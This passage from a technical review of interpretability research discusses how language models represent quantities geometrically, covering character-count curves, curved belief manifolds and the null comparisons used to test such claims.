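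At fixed points in the text, the experimenters grouped the vectors from 256 expressions by whether a given node was true or false. They then calculated how many random directions the two groups need, on average, to remain separable. If that number is 20, the capacity is 2/20, or 0.1. Any two groups of this size can be separated in several thousand coordinates, so the number of directions needed is more informative than whether a boundary exists. The calculation also doesn't require training a probe.

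A node's capacity at layer 20 rose sharply just before the model wrote the node's value, then dropped. It rose again, less strongly, when the model used the value to evaluate the parent node. Linear probes could still recover a node's value with more than 90% accuracy while the model evaluated the next two nodes, although the capacity had fallen almost to the level of random labels. Chun, Polo and Chung suggest that high probe accuracy shows that the model retains a value, while high capacity shows that the value is ready for use.

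The first rise is partly expected. The model is about to write "True" or "False", and its output layer chooses between them linearly, so the two groups must become separable somewhere before the output. The second rise is more interesting, but it could reflect the model preparing to write the child nodes' values, which it normally repeats when it evaluates the parent. In a control, the prompt told the model to replace this step with asterisks. The children's capacities still rose, so this preparation cannot be the whole explanation.

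The separation could also arise because a child's value is correlated with its parent's. If the three operators are equally common and values are evenly split, the two values match in two thirds of cases, so grouping by the child's value partly groups by the parent's, which the model is about to write. However, the boundaries for the left and right children pointed in different directions, and each direction stayed much the same from node to node. If the parent's value were the only source of separation, one shared direction would be more likely.

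The same rise and fall appeared when the model compared facts about applicants, such as age and income, with a list of eligibility rules. This makes it less likely that the result is specific to logical expressions. But the evidence is still about timing, because the experimenters didn't lower a node's capacity to see whether the model then got the parent wrong. They also acknowledge that the measure assumes the model mainly relies on linear separability.

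### Interventions on curved features

Experimenters can show that a network uses a structure by changing the network's activations while it runs. In the best-known early example, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular arrangements of the days of the week and the months of the year. They used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

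A circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day, including from Saturday to Monday. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B such problems and intervened on the circles in the models' activations. They concluded that the models use these circles to compute the answers.

#### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces a complete computation on curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. Many documents have lines of limited width, and a model continuing one has to predict where each line ends. It must count the characters so far in the line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Its input consists of tokens rather than characters, so it doesn't receive the width directly.

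The researchers first found ten dictionary features that responded to overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35–55 and 45–65, which suggested a continuous curve. They then averaged the layer 2 activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. A linear regression could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher relying on a probe might have concluded that the model represents the count along a straight line.

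They ran two interventions on the count:

- **Removing the subspace.** They set the activations' components along the curve's leading principal directions to zero and compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same dimension. Removing the curve's subspace greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens.
- **Substituting a different count.** In one prompt with a 50-character limit, the line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". With a space, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line. The researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for another count. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

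A random subspace is a fairly weak comparison because it usually contains very little of the activations' variance. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, six random directions contain about 0.15% of the variance on average, while the leading directions of a curve can contain much more. Intervening on any subspace with that much variance might disrupt the model, but the small effect on other tokens makes that explanation unlikely here. The substitution is even stronger evidence because it inserts a specific wrong count and tests whether the model makes the corresponding decision.

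Gurnee and colleagues also looked at which parts of the model use the curve. An attention head multiplies the vectors at two positions by learned matrices and attends more strongly when the results align. The model represents line width on a separate curve, stored at the line-break tokens. Before the multiplication, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In certain heads, the multiplication rotates one curve onto the other, which raises the highest similarity to close to 1. This peak occurs when the count is slightly below the width, so these heads attend most strongly to the line break when the line is almost full. A random head from the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

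This analysis identifies a component that uses the curve, which measuring capacity cannot do. It also explains the curvature. If the model stored each number as a position on a straight line, the head's multiplication would produce a value that grows with both numbers instead of peaking where they match. With at least two dimensions, the head can rotate one set of vectors to match the other. The model uses several heads with different offsets because one head alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

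The arrangement is simpler near the end of the model. There, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers also found character sequences that disrupt the counting mechanism, which test the explanation through ordinary input, without forcing the activations into states that no text would produce.

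This is the most complete case for a curved structure that a network uses, but it covers only one model and one task. The researchers could average activations by character count because they knew which quantity to look for. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of work and becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to quantify.

#### Steering along a curve or across it

Substituting average vectors shows that positions on the curve matter, but doesn't compare the curve with a straight path between the same two points. Sarfati and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from normal distributions with different means and spreads. The model's probabilities for the next number are also approximately normally distributed, and their mean and spread show what the model has inferred about the list.

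After the model had processed 500 numbers, the researchers recorded activations at layer 15, near the end of the model. When they varied the numbers' mean and kept the spread fixed, the average activations traced a curve. Varying the spread traced another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. They then moved the activations from the position for one mean to that for another, either in a straight line or along the curve. Both paths shifted the mean of the model's predictions. The straight path also increased the predictions' spread, while the curved path left it nearly unchanged over a certain range. Others independently reproduced this result.

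The straight path is a more demanding comparison than a random direction, since it has the same endpoints as the curve and should also change the mean. It has side effects because it passes through activations that the model rarely or never produces from such lists. The curved path consists of the model's usual activations for the intermediate means, so inserting them close to the output should produce the model's usual predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that straight-line steering can change more than intended, but weaker evidence that the model reaches its estimates by moving along the curve.

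Adding the change for a new mean to the change for a new spread predicted the activations well near the point where the two curves cross, but poorly when both the mean and the spread were far from their values at that point. Experimenters who want to change both at once would need to map the whole surface.

### Null comparisons

A result from geometry can have several explanations that do not involve the claimed structure. Each of these comparisons keeps some properties of the original measurement and removes others:

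| Comparison | What stays the same | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and group sizes | Any grouping of this many points would look separate |
| Untrained network | The inputs and architecture | The structure comes from the inputs or architecture without learning |
| Matched Gaussian data | The mean, covariance and number of points | The result follows from how variance is spread over linear directions |
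| Random directions | The size of the intervention | Any disturbance of this size would change the output |

A shuffled-label control is essential for interpreting capacity, because capacity's baseline depends on the number of points. When Cohen and colleagues randomly reassigned images to categories, AlexNet's capacity stayed constant from layer to layer. With the real categories, it rose to about ten times the shuffled level in the last layers. Ruling out a confound requires a crossed design as well as shuffling. Shuffling also doesn't affect a dimension estimate for the whole cloud, which uses no labels.

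An untrained network shows how much structure comes from the inputs and architecture alone. In AlexNet with random weights, capacity hardly improved with depth. Feeding shuffled text to a trained language model is a complementary test, since it changes the input and keeps the learned weights. Neither test shows that the network uses the structure it has learned.

Matched Gaussian data, which have the same covariance as the real data, are useful only for testing measures that depend on more than the covariance. The participation ratio doesn't, so it is the same for both datasets apart from sampling error. For TwoNN, the comparison can show that distances between neighbours contain information beyond the linear spread, as Ansuini and colleagues found in VGG-16. The Gaussian sample needs as many points and coordinates as the real one, since Chun and colleagues showed that both numbers affect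 estimates of dimension.

Which Gaussian to use depends on the claim being tested. A single Gaussian for the whole cloud removes any separate groups, so it can test whether groups exist. Using a separate Gaussian for each group instead keeps the centres and linear spread, and tests whether the groups' curvature or finer shape adds anything.

Random directions need to match the intervention in size, and preferably also in how much the activations normally vary along them. The steering test on Qwen3-14B used 20 random directions, which is too few.

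Random directions can also be used to test whether two structures overlap more than expected by chance. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the average activations for words into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and a part specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. They compared each overlap between these parts with those for 200 random subspaces of the same dimension. In six language models, the word and class parts were nearly at right angles, while the combination part overlapped with both.

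Another experiment in the same paper shows why these four comparisons may not be enough. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial language in which words and classes affected the next token separately, with no effect specific to a combination. Networks with ReLU units still developed a small combination part, which the paper's test detected in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks cannot develop one. A trained network's activations can therefore contain structure that its training data lacks. Where practical, training a second network on data built without the structure can show whether this has happened.
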